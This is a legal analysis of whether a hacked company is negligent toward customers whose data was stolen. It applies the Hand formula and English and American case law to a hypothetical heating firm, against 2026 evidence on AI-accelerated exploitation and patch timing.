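Lord Reid returned to small risks in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), or *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, the second lawsuit over the Sydney Harbour fire. This time the claimants were shipowners with better evidence, and they won. The Privy Council concluded that the defendants' engineer ought to have known that furnace oil on water could catch fire, though only in very exceptional circumstances. Lord Reid said a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineer had no such reason, because the leak was wasting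 oil, and he could not justify doing nothing "when it was so easy to prevent it" (quoted in *The Wagon Mound No.2*, a summary for law students).

Under *Wagon Mound (No 2)*, a reasonable company takes the cheapest precautions even against small risks, whatever AI companies announce. Calder would have had difficulty defending a decision to leave automatic updates switched off on its office computers even in 2019. The announcements matter for more expensive precautions, where a company could once have said that the risk was too small to justify the money.

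American lawyers often express this comparison as a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier while a tug was moving other barges. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reduced the owner's compensation. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

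Hand wrote the formula to explain why there could be no general rule about leaving a barge unattended. The danger changes with place and time, he said, and is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. He cited an earlier decision against an owner who had left a barge unattended despite storm warnings, and another that excused an owner when there was no sign of danger. A capability announcement can work like a storm warning, raising P, the probability of harm, for everyone exposed to attack. Hand held only that the *Anna C* should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

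Judges and juries seldom put numbers into the Hand formula. Hand admitted in *Moisan v Loftus* (1949) that statistics on probability were never available. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists the same three considerations (the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions) without a formula, and section 5B of the New South Wales Act adds the social usefulness of the activity. The formula still helps identify which facts a capability announcement changes.

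### An invented example

In this invented example, a company installs updates monthly, and a successful attack would cause £2 million of loss, most of it to customers. Installing updates within three days would cost £50,000 a year, mainly for staff and testing, and would prevent 90% of the attacks that now succeed. The benefit to compare with the £50,000 is the current yearly probability of a successful attack multiplied by £2 million and by 0.9.

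| Yearly risk under monthly updates | When attacks come | Loss averted by three-day updates | Cost | Negligent to stay monthly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Mostly after three days | £18,000 | £50,000 | No |
| About 2.8% | Mostly after three days | £50,000 | £50,000 | Break-even |
| 6% | Mostly after three days | £108,000 | £50,000 | Yes |
| 6% | 70% within three days | £36,000 | £50,000 | No |

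In the first three rows, a company that was careful enough at a 1% risk becomes negligent once the risk passes about 2.8%, even though its behavior hasn't changed. Most people expect a capability announcement to work this way.

In the last row, the risk is still 6%, so the expected loss is £120,000 a year, but attackers have become so quick that 70% of attacks arrive within three days of a fix. Three-day updating can stop only the other 30%, which saves £36,000 a year. The case for this precaution no longer holds, even though the threat has got worse.

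When faster attacks make rapid updates less worthwhile, some other precaution will usually become more worthwhile. Suppose that for £30,000 a year the company could separate its systems, so that an intruder would do half the damage. When attackers are slow, three-day updates leave only £12,000 of expected loss, so adding separation would save just £6,000. When attackers are fast, the company would do better to stay on monthly updates and pay for separation, which would cut the expected loss from £120,000 to £60,000.

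Claimants choose which precaution to allege, and they would do well to choose a narrow one, as Hand did. Updating only its remote-access software within three days might cost the company £5,000. If half of all attacks came through that software, the faster update would save £18,000 even with the fast attackers. A company could therefore be negligent for not speeding up that update, even if it was justified in not speeding up all of them.

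The size of the loss (L) matters just as much as its probability (P). In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a mechanic with one good eye, because an injury to that eye would blind him, even if it did not need to give them to his colleagues. Calder knows from its records which customers are elderly or ill, so it has a stronger reason than most heating firms to keep its booking system running in winter.

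### How fast attackers and defenders were moving

Nobody can calculate P from a capability announcement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the levels at which AI developers say a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous. It concludes that many are based only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence from real attacks. The paper proposes using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that combines probabilities for the separate steps of an attack and updates them as evidence comes in. An expert witness could build one for Calder, but would need data on real attacks.

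The best-known annual count of data breaches comes from the American telecoms company Verizon. Its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in, for the first time in the 19 years of the series. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) links AI to 31% of the breaches, but a careful lawyer would not rely on that claim in court. Verizon's researchers blamed companies' growing inability to keep up with fixes more than they blamed AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026).

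Verizon's figures on patch windows rest partly on records from the security company Qualys. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes more than a billion anonymised repair records over four yearly reports, all for flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers are already using. The non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) recounts in *Security Stagflation* that the average time to fix such a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than the year before. Calder's 19 days is well below that average, though the comparison is a little unfair because an organisation with thousands of computers has to fix every one of them before the repair counts as complete.

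Google's analysts measure the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack. It was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks began before the fix was released. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published the estimate alongside findings from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, which Kutscher (2026) summarises in *M-Trends 2026*. Mandiant's clients are a select group, since companies hire it when they are in serious trouble. A few flaws that spies used in secret for months can also lower the average a great deal.

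The security firm VulnCheck records the date when evidence first appears that someone has exploited a flaw, and compares it with the date the flaw was published in the international register. It looks at the full range of gaps between the two dates. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) compares 495 flaws from the first half of 2026 with 884 from 2025.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | January to June 2026 (495 flaws) |
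|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year after | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

The second row matters most for Calder. A company that actually updates every month is safe from first attacks that come later than that, and no company can install a fix that does not yet exist. Updating more often than monthly therefore helps most with flaws that attackers reach within the month, and the share of those flaws rose from 9% to 15%. The median gap also fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). This is evidence of acceleration, but more than three fifths of the flaws in 2026 had no known attack in their first month.

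These measures are rough. VulnCheck counts a flaw once whether attackers used it against one victim or ten thousand. Garrity (2026) explains in *State of Exploitation 2026* that the publication date is a proxy for when defenders often learn of a flaw. Software makers sometimes issue a public warning earlier, so an attack on publication day may not have used a true zero-day. The security company Rapid7 reports a much shorter interval. In its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time for serious, newly disclosed flaws to reach the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. Rapid7 counts only new flaws, so flaws that attackers first exploit years after publication would lengthen VulnCheck's median but not Rapid7's.

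The date of the first attack on a flaw is also weak evidence of when Calder itself would be attacked. After Microsoft fixed flaws in its SharePoint software in July 2025, Mandiant found that at least two groups had exploited them before the fix and three more did so afterwards. The early groups are often spies with particular targets, while a heating company is more likely to be attacked by the criminals who follow. Faster updates can therefore protect Calder even from flaws with a negative time to exploit, and a defendant who cites the average of "minus 7 days" to show that updating is pointless is misusing that figure.

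It is harder to establish how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and wrote that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) of Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, and saw a trend towards stability. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. Garrity thinks frontier models have so far probably helped defenders more than attackers. However, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google has found with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google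 thinks it may have prevented this.

Most of this evidence predates wide public access to strong models, and even VulnCheck's latest figures stop at the end of June. Those figures would support a modest increase in P for an attack in May. For Calder's attack in November, the customers would need later data or an expert willing to infer the increase from the models' capabilities. That expert would have to explain why the attacks had not shown up in the first half of the year.

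### Companies that were already behind

Averages also hide the companies most likely to end up in court. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run old software, have few security staff and struggle to install fixes quickly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had two-factor authentication and 19% had trained any staff in security in the previous year.

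Murphy and Stone think these companies were making a bet that was often sensible until recently. Skilled hackers were scarce and there were far more vulnerable companies than they could attack, so a dull target could expect to escape notice. AI changes the bet by doing the skilled work, letting unskilled people attempt attacks, and removing the personal habits that help investigators identify a culprit. Their paper predates Mythos and makes an economic argument without measuring attacks. A claimant could still use it to argue that P might rise faster for Calder than for a bank, which sophisticated attackers were targeting anyway.

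They also point out that a hacked company rarely pays for all the harm to its customers, so it has a financial reason to ignore that harm when deciding how much to spend. Hand's formula includes it. The *Anna C*'s owner was suing over its own barge, but Hand worked out what care it owed by considering the danger to other vessels. If Calder's managers had budgeted only for four days of lost bookings, they would have left the harm to customers out of L.

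The two famous disasters in the paper show how much depends on the precaution a claimant chooses. Microsoft had released the relevant fix about two months before the WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected hundreds of thousands of computers, so ordinary monthly updating would have been enough. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, heard about a serious flaw in March 2017 and believed it had finished installing the fix within days, but it had missed one old web application. Intruders used that application from 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and took records on about 148 million Americans. An accurate list of the company's software, which an internal audit had recommended years earlier, would have helped those people, but a stricter deadline for installing fixes would not.

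Lack of money is a weak defence for such firms. Courts generally weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, without asking whether the particular defendant can afford it. The Privy Council did consider a landowner's resources in *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), but lightning had started the fire on his land, and he had not taken on the hazard as part of a business. Calder chose to keep 60,000 sets of bank details. If it cannot afford to protect them, Lord Reid's remark about cricket grounds suggests that it should hold fewer, which would also cost less than most security products.

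### What everyone else does, and what they could buy

Calder's best evidence on breach may be that most firms of its size do the same. English courts give real weight to general practice unless it is clearly bad, as Mr Justice Swanwick did in *Stokes*. The best-known American decision on the point gives it less weight.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage in Delaware on a fair night, met a gale off New Jersey, and lost a barge each. Radio weather reports would have sent them into shelter, as four other tows did put in, but the tugs' only radio sets belonged to the crews and were broken. The tug owner could point out that only one towing line supplied its crews with sets, but the Second Circuit still held it liable in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Whitney's case brief for economics students, *The T.J. Hooper*,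 quotes Judge Hand's opinion, which accepted that common practice is usually reasonable but warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", so courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Since some owners had thought radios necessary, Hand concluded that "they were right, and the others too slack".

Some claimants will surely apply Hand's reasoning about radios to AI security products. But Hand relied on particular facts. A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave great protection, and a captain who heard the forecast knew what to do. The argument for an AI product depends on how strong the evidence is on those same points.

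By late 2026, there is fairly good evidence that scanning code with AI is a reasonable precaution for a company that writes its own software, since models that are good at finding flaws are on general sale. But the company also needs to fix the flaws it finds. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, June 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had identified an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source software, and that developers had confirmed fixes for only 97 by 22 May. CIS similarly complains that reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to repair them is not growing. A company that buys a scanner but cannot act on its results will have a list of known dangers, which a claimant will ask to see.

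A heating company does not write software, so a flaw-finding model would be nearly useless to it. Products that watch a network for odd behaviour and cut off infected machines might help Calder, and security firms sold them long before Mythos. They are designed to catch activity such as the bulk copying of customer records. The customers should plead that Calder had no effective monitoring, without mentioning AI. They would then have to prove what the product cost and how well it worked, as the cargo owners did with radios, but they could avoid the harder argument about whether a frontier model is standard equipment.

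Prices and quality keep changing, so a judgment about whether any one product is a reasonable precaution soon goes out of date. In 1928, a toy could become a necessity within a few years. AI models have changed faster than that, so a court will need evidence of what a buyer like Calder could get in the month of the attack.

### Following a recognised framework

Several American states have tried to spare companies some of this uncertainty. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence to a tort claim that its poor security caused a data breach, if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. These frameworks include the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST and the Critical Security Controls from CIS. How extensive the programme must be depends on the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data, and the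 cost and availability of security tools. The Act expressly sets no minimum standard, so a business without such a programme is not negligent for that reason alone.

Other states offer less protection. Connecticut's 2021 law and Texas's 2025 law shield a company that followed a framework from punitive damages, but leave it liable for customers' actual losses. The Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees and has lighter requirements for the smallest. With 180 staff, Calder would have to follow a full framework to qualify there.

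These laws can leave the standard unchanged as attacks get likelier and faster. The CIS controls call for updates monthly or more often, so an Ohio firm on a monthly cycle could satisfy that item even if a jury would have thought it far too slow for November 2026. When a publisher revises its framework, Ohio gives businesses a year to comply. The legislature accepted this to give companies a reason to adopt a framework at all, and most firms that lag in security would be much safer if they adopted one.

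Under Utah's 2021 law, a company loses the defence if it had actual notice of a threat to its data, failed to take known remedies within a reasonable time, and suffered a data breach as a result. A general announcement about what AI can do is probably too vague to count as notice, but a supplier's message that attackers are using a flaw in Calder's remote-access software would be much more likely to count.

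England has no equivalent. A Cyber Essentials certificate would help Calder to show that it took care, but it would not bar the claim.

### Have expectations risen?

Law firms advising clients in the summer of 2026 disagreed about what all this meant. Simon and colleagues, of the American firm Skadden, went furthest in arguing that expectations are rising. They thought companies that measure their patch cycles "in weeks, rather than minutes" were unlikely to satisfy regulators and customers, and that American claimants might cite AI-enabled defensive tools as evidence of what is reasonable. In Britain, Ropes & Gray's *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now* (2026) predicted that security would increasingly be judged against what was technically possible and commercially available at the time, including AI products. It recommended a 24-hour target for the most severe flaws and described 30 days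 as no longer viable for systems exposed to attack.

The strongest version of this argument needs no new law. The probability of an attack (P) has risen, attackers need less time, better tools are on sale, and governments have said so publicly, so a precaution that was optional in 2024 now passes Hand's test. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company is not excused just because its peers also failed to take the precaution. Regulators have also begun to mention AI in their guidance on defence. Alston & Bird's *Five Risks GCs Should Know About Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites the US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which highlighted AI's role in defending against threats, and New York's Department of Financial Services, which said on 21 May that frontier models may warrant stronger defences.

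The opposing argument is that courts have dealt with this problem before. Offit Kurman's *AI, Data Breaches, and an Old Lesson from the Law of Bailment* (2026) draws on *Claflin v Meyer* (1878), in which a New York court held that a warehouse keeper did not have to pay merely because burglars had stolen a customer's goods. The customer had to show that the warehouse had taken less care than a prudent person would. Burglars have improved their methods many times since then, but warehouse keepers are still not liable for every theft. On this view, a company should record the risks it considered and the safeguards it chose, but it need not deploy the newest AI products or spend without limit. Evidence from the first half of 2026 supports this view, because attackers had exploited so few of the flaws that AI tools found.

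Offit Kurman and Skadden disagree less than they first appear to. Offit Kurman accepts that reasonable care is not static and that security which looked adequate five years ago may not look adequate five years from now. Skadden does not claim that a court has rewritten the test. They still disagree about how fast the standard is changing, but both have little to go on, since neither can cite a judgment about an attack after April 2026. Both firms also sell advice, and warning that older security is no longer enough helps bring in business. Skadden's note carries a notice that state laws treat it as advertising.

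Official advice is a better guide to what a judge would expect of an ordinary company, and it falls between them. The ministers and the Five Eyes agencies mainly asked for familiar measures, done sooner. The agencies also told defenders to use AI deliberately to strengthen their defences, which gives Skadden's side some support, but they named no product and set no deadline in minutes. The firmest official deadline for a British business is still the 14 days in Cyber Essentials, which predates Mythos.

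A rule requiring companies to install updates within minutes would also ignore half of Hand's comparison, the burden of the precaution. Updates sometimes break things, and a company that installs them untested puts itself and its customers at risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines. A bad update could take down Calder's booking system in January as easily as a hacker could, and leave the elderly man just as cold.

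For an attack in November 2026, the customers could probably show that Calder should have updated its remote-access software sooner. The software faces the internet, a fix was available, and speeding up updates for one product would be a small burden. Calder also overran the Cyber Essentials limit. The customers would find it much harder to show that a heating company should have acted within 24 hours, or updated every system that quickly. Calder's best defence would be that it followed Alston & Bird's advice to rank flaws by exposure and likely damage and to keep a dated record of its decisions, provided that the record shows the remote-access update near the top. If Calder left that update for the monthly round, the record would help the customers.

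## Whether there is a duty to guard against a criminal's attack

Calder could admit that a careful company would have updated its remote-access software sooner and still win, because the law may not have required it to protect its customers from the intruder. Calder didn't steal the records; it failed to stop the person who did. In England and most of the United States, nobody has a general duty to prevent a stranger's crime against someone else, even a foreseeable one. The customers have to show why Calder in particular owed them protection. New evidence that attacks are likely helps them show this in some courts and hardly at all in others.

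### Harming people and failing to protect them

In July 2008 two police officers in Huddersfield were struggling to arrest a suspected drug dealer when the group knocked over Elizabeth Robinson, a frail woman of 76. She won in the UK Supreme Court's *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018) because the officers' own actions had put her in danger. If an officer had merely failed to stop the suspect from pushing her over, which English lawyers call an omission, she would ordinarily have had no claim.

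The leading case on the duty to guard against other people's crimes is the House of Lords' *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow. Littlewoods bought a cinema in 1976 and left it empty. Vandals got in several times and once tried to light a fire. In July somebody burned the cinema down and damaged the buildings next door. The neighbours lost because Littlewoods had not known of any fire risk, as The Times' *Duty to neighbouring properties* (1987) reported.

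The judges reached this result by different routes. Lord Mackay concentrated on probability, and thought that the more unpredictable a person's behaviour is, the more probable it must be before a court calls the resulting loss foreseeable. If later courts had followed him, a capability announcement could have done a great deal for Calder's customers. Lord Goff started instead from the rule that there is no general duty to prevent third parties from causing damage, and he allowed four exceptions. A defendant may owe a duty if:

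- he has taken on responsibility for the victim's safety;
- he has control over the wrongdoer, as a prison has over its inmates;
- he has created a danger that other people may exploit;
- he knows, or could easily find out, that trespassers are creating a danger on his property.

Later courts relied mainly on Lord Goff's speech, so proof that a crime has become more likely does little to help a claimant whose case fits none of the exceptions.

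The UK Supreme Court's *Michael and others v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015) shows how far the rule goes. On 5 August 2009 Joanna Michael dialled 999 and told a Gwent Police call handler that her ex-boyfriend had found her with another man, bitten her ear and threatened to kill her. She said he had driven the other man home and was coming back. Gwent passed a summary that left out the threat to the neighbouring South Wales Police, which gave the call a lower priority. Her ex-boyfriend had stabbed her to death by the time officers arrived.

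In *Michael*, five of the seven justices held that the police had owed the victim no duty in negligence. Clyde & Co's *Police* (2015) explains that the result would be the same even if the police had credible evidence of a specific and imminent threat to her life. The majority reasoned that the police owe their duty to keep the peace to the public at large, and that the new duty her family wanted "could not be rationally confined". An announcement that criminals have better tools identifies neither a criminal nor a victim, so after *Michael* it cannot by itself create a duty in England.

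Her family also argued that the call handler had assumed responsibility for her safety. Lord Toulson rejected this because the handler had assured her only that she would pass the call on. The Supreme Court also found no assumption of responsibility in *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019). The council had housed a mother and her two sons, one of them severely disabled, next to a family it knew to be persistently antisocial, and the neighbours harassed them for years. The council's social workers were involved with the boys, but the court held that this did not amount to an undertaking to protect them from the neighbours. The court reached the same conclusion in *HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023), where a council had investigated reports that a girl was being abused at home and decided to assess the family with a view to care proceedings, but did not follow through.

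*HXA* helps Calder. If Calder's directors had discussed the ministers' letter in May and resolved to install updates faster, the minutes would be damaging evidence of what Calder knew, but would not show that it had promised its customers anything.

The defendants in these cases were police forces and councils, and the majority in *Michael* was openly reluctant to make the public pay for a crime the state had not committed. The omissions rule would still protect Calder, a heating company, as it protects the police. Lord Reed explained in both *Robinson* and *Poole* that public bodies owe duties in negligence on the same principles as private people.

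### The exceptions open to Calder's customers

The elderly man in hospital has the best argument that Calder assumed responsibility for him. Calder asked his household about his health so that it could put him first in a breakdown, and he may have relied on that by not arranging other help. The strength of that argument depends on what Calder told him. A leaflet guaranteeing priority customers a visit within 24 hours comes close to a promise, while a tick-box on a form probably does not. He may also have a contract with Calder, which would give him an easier claim.

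Anthropic's announcement would be relevant to whether Calder made that promise only if Calder had raised the subject with its customers. Suppose it had emailed them in May to say that it had read the ministers' letter and had made their data safe against AI-driven attacks. A customer who then left her bank details on file could argue that she had relied on that assurance.

The exception for exploitable dangers is more promising for the other customers. Lord Goff's example was a villager who buys the fireworks for a Guy Fawkes display and keeps them in an unlocked garden shed, where mischievous boys play with them and burn down the house next door. Sixty thousand sets of bank details on a computer with a publicly known flaw are a little like those fireworks. The comparison was weaker when only skilled hackers could get in, so an announcement helps the customers here as evidence that almost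 anyone now can. But bank details are not dangerous in themselves, and their theft harms only the people they belong to, not an unconnected person like the neighbour in Lord Goff's example.

*Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, also concerned an empty cinema. An architect visited the building, in Leeds, and allegedly left the door unlocked. An intruder got in, and a fire caused millions of pounds' worth of damage. The first judge treated the claim as a pure omission and dismissed it. The Court of Appeal let it go to trial because the complaint was about how the architect had carried out his own visit. Calder's customers could similarly argue that Calder acted when it collected their details and put them on a computer connected to the internet.

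### Warren v DSG Retail

A few months before *Rushbond*, a High Court judge rejected a negligence claim against a hacked company. In 2018 the retailer DSG, which ran Currys PC World, discovered that intruders had put malware on the tills in its shops. The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined it £500,000 for poor security, and DSG appealed. Darren Warren, a customer, sued for £5,000 for distress, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2021).

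In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), Mr Justice Saini struck out Warren's claims for breach of confidence and misuse of private information because both require positive conduct by the defendant, and DSG was a victim of the attack. He also struck out the negligence claim. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* summarises his reasons: being a customer did not create a close enough relationship, a duty would not be fair, just or reasonable, and Warren had suffered no loss that negligence law recognises. The judge also relied on *Smeaton v Equifax* (2013), in which the Court of Appeal saw no need for a duty in negligence where data-protection law already regulated the matter.

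Parliament had already required DSG to keep data secure, and Warren could still sue under that statute. The law firm BCLP therefore warned businesses that the decision would not free them from their statutory duties.

The judge's finding on loss would not defeat the claims of the Calder customer who paid a fake £4,000 bill or the man in hospital. The judge's other reasons would still apply to them, and none depends on how likely the attack was. A claimant could therefore prove that every retailer expected to be hacked and still lose on duty. The better way to attack *Warren* is through *Rushbond*. The Court of Appeal could overrule *Warren*, a High Court decision, and the judge's account of DSG as a mere victim looks weaker once a court accepts that an architect who let an intruder in committed a careless act of his own. But *Rushbond* concerned damage to a building, and no statute regulated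 how the architect locked up. An English lawyer would probably advise Calder's customers to sue under data-protection law and add negligence only for losses that law does not cover.

### Landlords, tenants and the American rule

American courts also start from the rule that no one has a duty to protect a stranger from crime, but they have been more willing to find relationships that override it. When Sarah Kline moved into an apartment building in Washington, D.C. in 1959, it had a doorman day and night and staff watching the lobby. By 1966 the doorman was gone, staff often left the desk unattended, and tenants were being robbed and assaulted in the corridors. That November an intruder assaulted and robbed Kline outside her own door, two months after another woman was attacked in the same hallway.

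In *Kline v 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp* (1970), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the landlord had a duty to protect its tenant because it knew about earlier crimes, expected more, and alone could control the corridors and entrances. The landlord did not have to guarantee her safety, but it had to keep up roughly the level of protection she had when she moved in.

Calder's customers are in some ways like Kline, since they could not install updates on Calder's computers. But the landlord's relationship with its tenants created the duty in *Kline*, and its knowledge of crime in its own corridors showed what the duty required. A capability announcement is more like a newspaper report that burglary is rising across the country. A message from Calder's software supplier that attackers were already using the flaw would be much closer to the earlier attack in Kline's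 hallway.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* organises the same ideas differently. Under section 7, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. Only a person who did not create the risk can rely on the rule that there is no duty to protect strangers, and even he owes a duty if he has one of the special relationships in section 40, such as landlord and tenant, innkeeper and guest, school and student, or employer and employee. The list does not include the relationship between a company and the people whose data it holds, but it is not exhaustive. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows somebody else's misconduct, so a capability announcement bears on whether the defendant took enough care.

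These sections cover physical and emotional harm. The American Law Institute deals with financial loss in a separate volume, which begins from the position that there is no general duty to avoid carelessly causing such loss. Most victims of data theft lose only money and time, so the *Restatement* helps them less than it first appears to.

### Pennsylvania: collecting data as conduct

Some American courts have avoided the problem of omissions by holding that a company that gathers data creates the risk of its theft. Thieves stole records on some 62,000 employees of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), including bank details and tax forms, and used them to file false tax returns. In *Dittman v UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court became, according to Ropes & Gray (2019), the first state supreme court to recognise a duty to use reasonable care with employees' sensitive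 data stored on an internet-accessible system. It also held that the rule against claims for purely financial loss did not bar the case.

Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court's Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach Actions* quotes the court as saying it was applying "the existing duty to a novel factual scenario". Anyone who acts must take care not to create an unreasonable risk for others, and UPMC had acted by collecting the data and storing it without adequate security. UPMC argued that the thieves' crime relieved it of responsibility. The court disagreed because UPMC's poor security had made such a crime foreseeable.

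The lower appeal court had thought a duty unnecessary because statutes already protected the data and employers had their own incentive to keep it safe, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a group that campaigns for business. This is close to the reasoning in *Warren*. The argument about incentives is weak, however, because a hacked company rarely pays for all the harm to other people, as Murphy and Stone argued.

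An announcement helps a claimant more in Pennsylvania than in England, because in Pennsylvania foreseeability is part of why the thief's crime does not excuse the company. But the court in *Dittman* found data theft foreseeable enough for a duty to exist eight years before Mythos. An announcement therefore adds little to the argument that a company like UPMC owed a duty, and much more to the argument about what precautions it should have taken.

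### Georgia: what a claimant has to allege

For some years defence lawyers cited Georgia as the opposite of Pennsylvania. In *Georgia Department of Labor v McConnell* (2019), a state agency accidentally disclosed a spreadsheet with the names, ages and social security numbers of thousands of benefits applicants. The state's supreme court held that the agency owed them no duty. *Georgia Supreme Court Clarifies There Is No Duty to Safeguard Personal Information*, a lawyer's commentary reposted by the blogger Dissent (2019), treated the decision as covering data breaches in general.

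That reading was too broad. The court rejected the duty McConnell had relied on, a supposed duty "to all the world" not to expose people to unreasonable risk, but expressly declined to consider whether a duty might have another source. Seven months later, in *Collins v Athens Orthopedic Clinic* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that patients whose data a criminal had stolen had suffered an injury they could sue for, but it did not decide whether the clinic had breached a duty.

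A federal appeals court then had to predict how Georgia's courts would rule. Carlos Ramirez had worked for a food company from 2007 to 2014. The Paradies Shops, which runs airport stores, later bought the company and its old personnel records. In October 2020 ransomware attackers copied files on more than 76,000 current and former employees, and someone else later claimed unemployment benefits in Ramirez's name in two states. The trial judge dismissed his case because he had not alleged that Paradies knew, or had any particular reason to know, of public announcements about data breaches.

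In *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops, LLC* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit reinstated Ramirez's negligence claim because he had alleged both a special relationship and a foreseeable risk. Paradies, his employer, had required his social security number as a condition of his job and kept it unencrypted in a database accessible from the internet. On foreseeability, he needed to allege only that Paradies had neglected security despite industry warnings about ransomware and advice from the government and Microsoft on preventing it. He did not have to show that Paradies knew it was a likely target. The judges thought it unfair to expect that much detail, because victims often know only what the company's letter about the breach tells them, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private.

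The judges also considered Paradies's size. It had over $1 billion in sales and more than 10,000 employees, and "judicial experience and common sense" suggested that such a company could have foreseen an attack. They contrasted it with a small business, which Georgia law defines as one with 300 or fewer employees or $30 million or less in yearly receipts. Calder, with 180 staff, would meet that definition, and a Georgia judge could not assume as readily that it had expected hackers.

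A warning to every kind of business would help an American claimant most on this question. A claimant suing over an attack in November 2026 could quote the Five Eyes statement of June, which American agencies signed, and argue that a company of any size should have expected to be attacked. She would still have to show that the defendant had required her to provide the data. The Eleventh Circuit repeated that Georgia does not extend duties merely because harm is foreseeable, and warned that Ramirez might find it harder to get past the next stage, where he would need evidence.

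Georgia's own Court of Appeals followed *Ramirez* in October 2025. In *Bland v Urology of Greater Atlanta*, it revived a claim over a 2021 attack that exposed the data of more than 79,000 patients and employees (Bloomberg Law, *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal*, 2025). It was the first appellate court in the state to recognise a duty to protect personal data, and it relied on the growth of medical identity theft and the practice's ability to prevent the attack. It gave no guidance on which security measures would be enough (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, 2026). In January 2026 a federal judge in Atlanta let three workers continue with a negligence claim over a 2023 data breach (Mealey's, *Only Employees' Negligence Claim Over Cyberattack Remains After Dismissal*, 2026).

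### Oregon and Illinois

Four months after *Bland*, another state's appeal court reached the opposite result on facts very like Calder's. Hackers got into the servers of an Oregon anaesthesia practice through a flaw in another company's firewall and took data on at least 750,000 patients. Parke Eldred alleged that thieves had then used his debit account to buy things, and that the practice had waited about five months to tell him about the breach.

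In *Eldred v. Oregon Anesthesiology Group* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of Eldred's negligence claim over a data breach. Oregon does not allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless the defendant had a duty beyond ordinary care, such as one arising from a special relationship or a contract. Eldred argued that fraud is exactly the harm to expect from a data breach. The court replied that foreseeability had never been enough for this kind of loss, because the concept is so broad that it would expose companies to "unbounded litigation". It also held that the federal health-privacy rules and the state's data-security statute did not create the special relationship he needed.

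The judges followed their own decision in *Paul v Providence Health System* (2010), about unencrypted patient records that thieves stole from an employee's car. Eldred's lawyers had accepted that *Paul* was correct, which left them little room to argue. Oregon's Supreme Court upheld the result in *Paul* in 2012 for a different reason. It has not decided whether a medical provider owes patients such a duty, so a later claimant could still ask it to.

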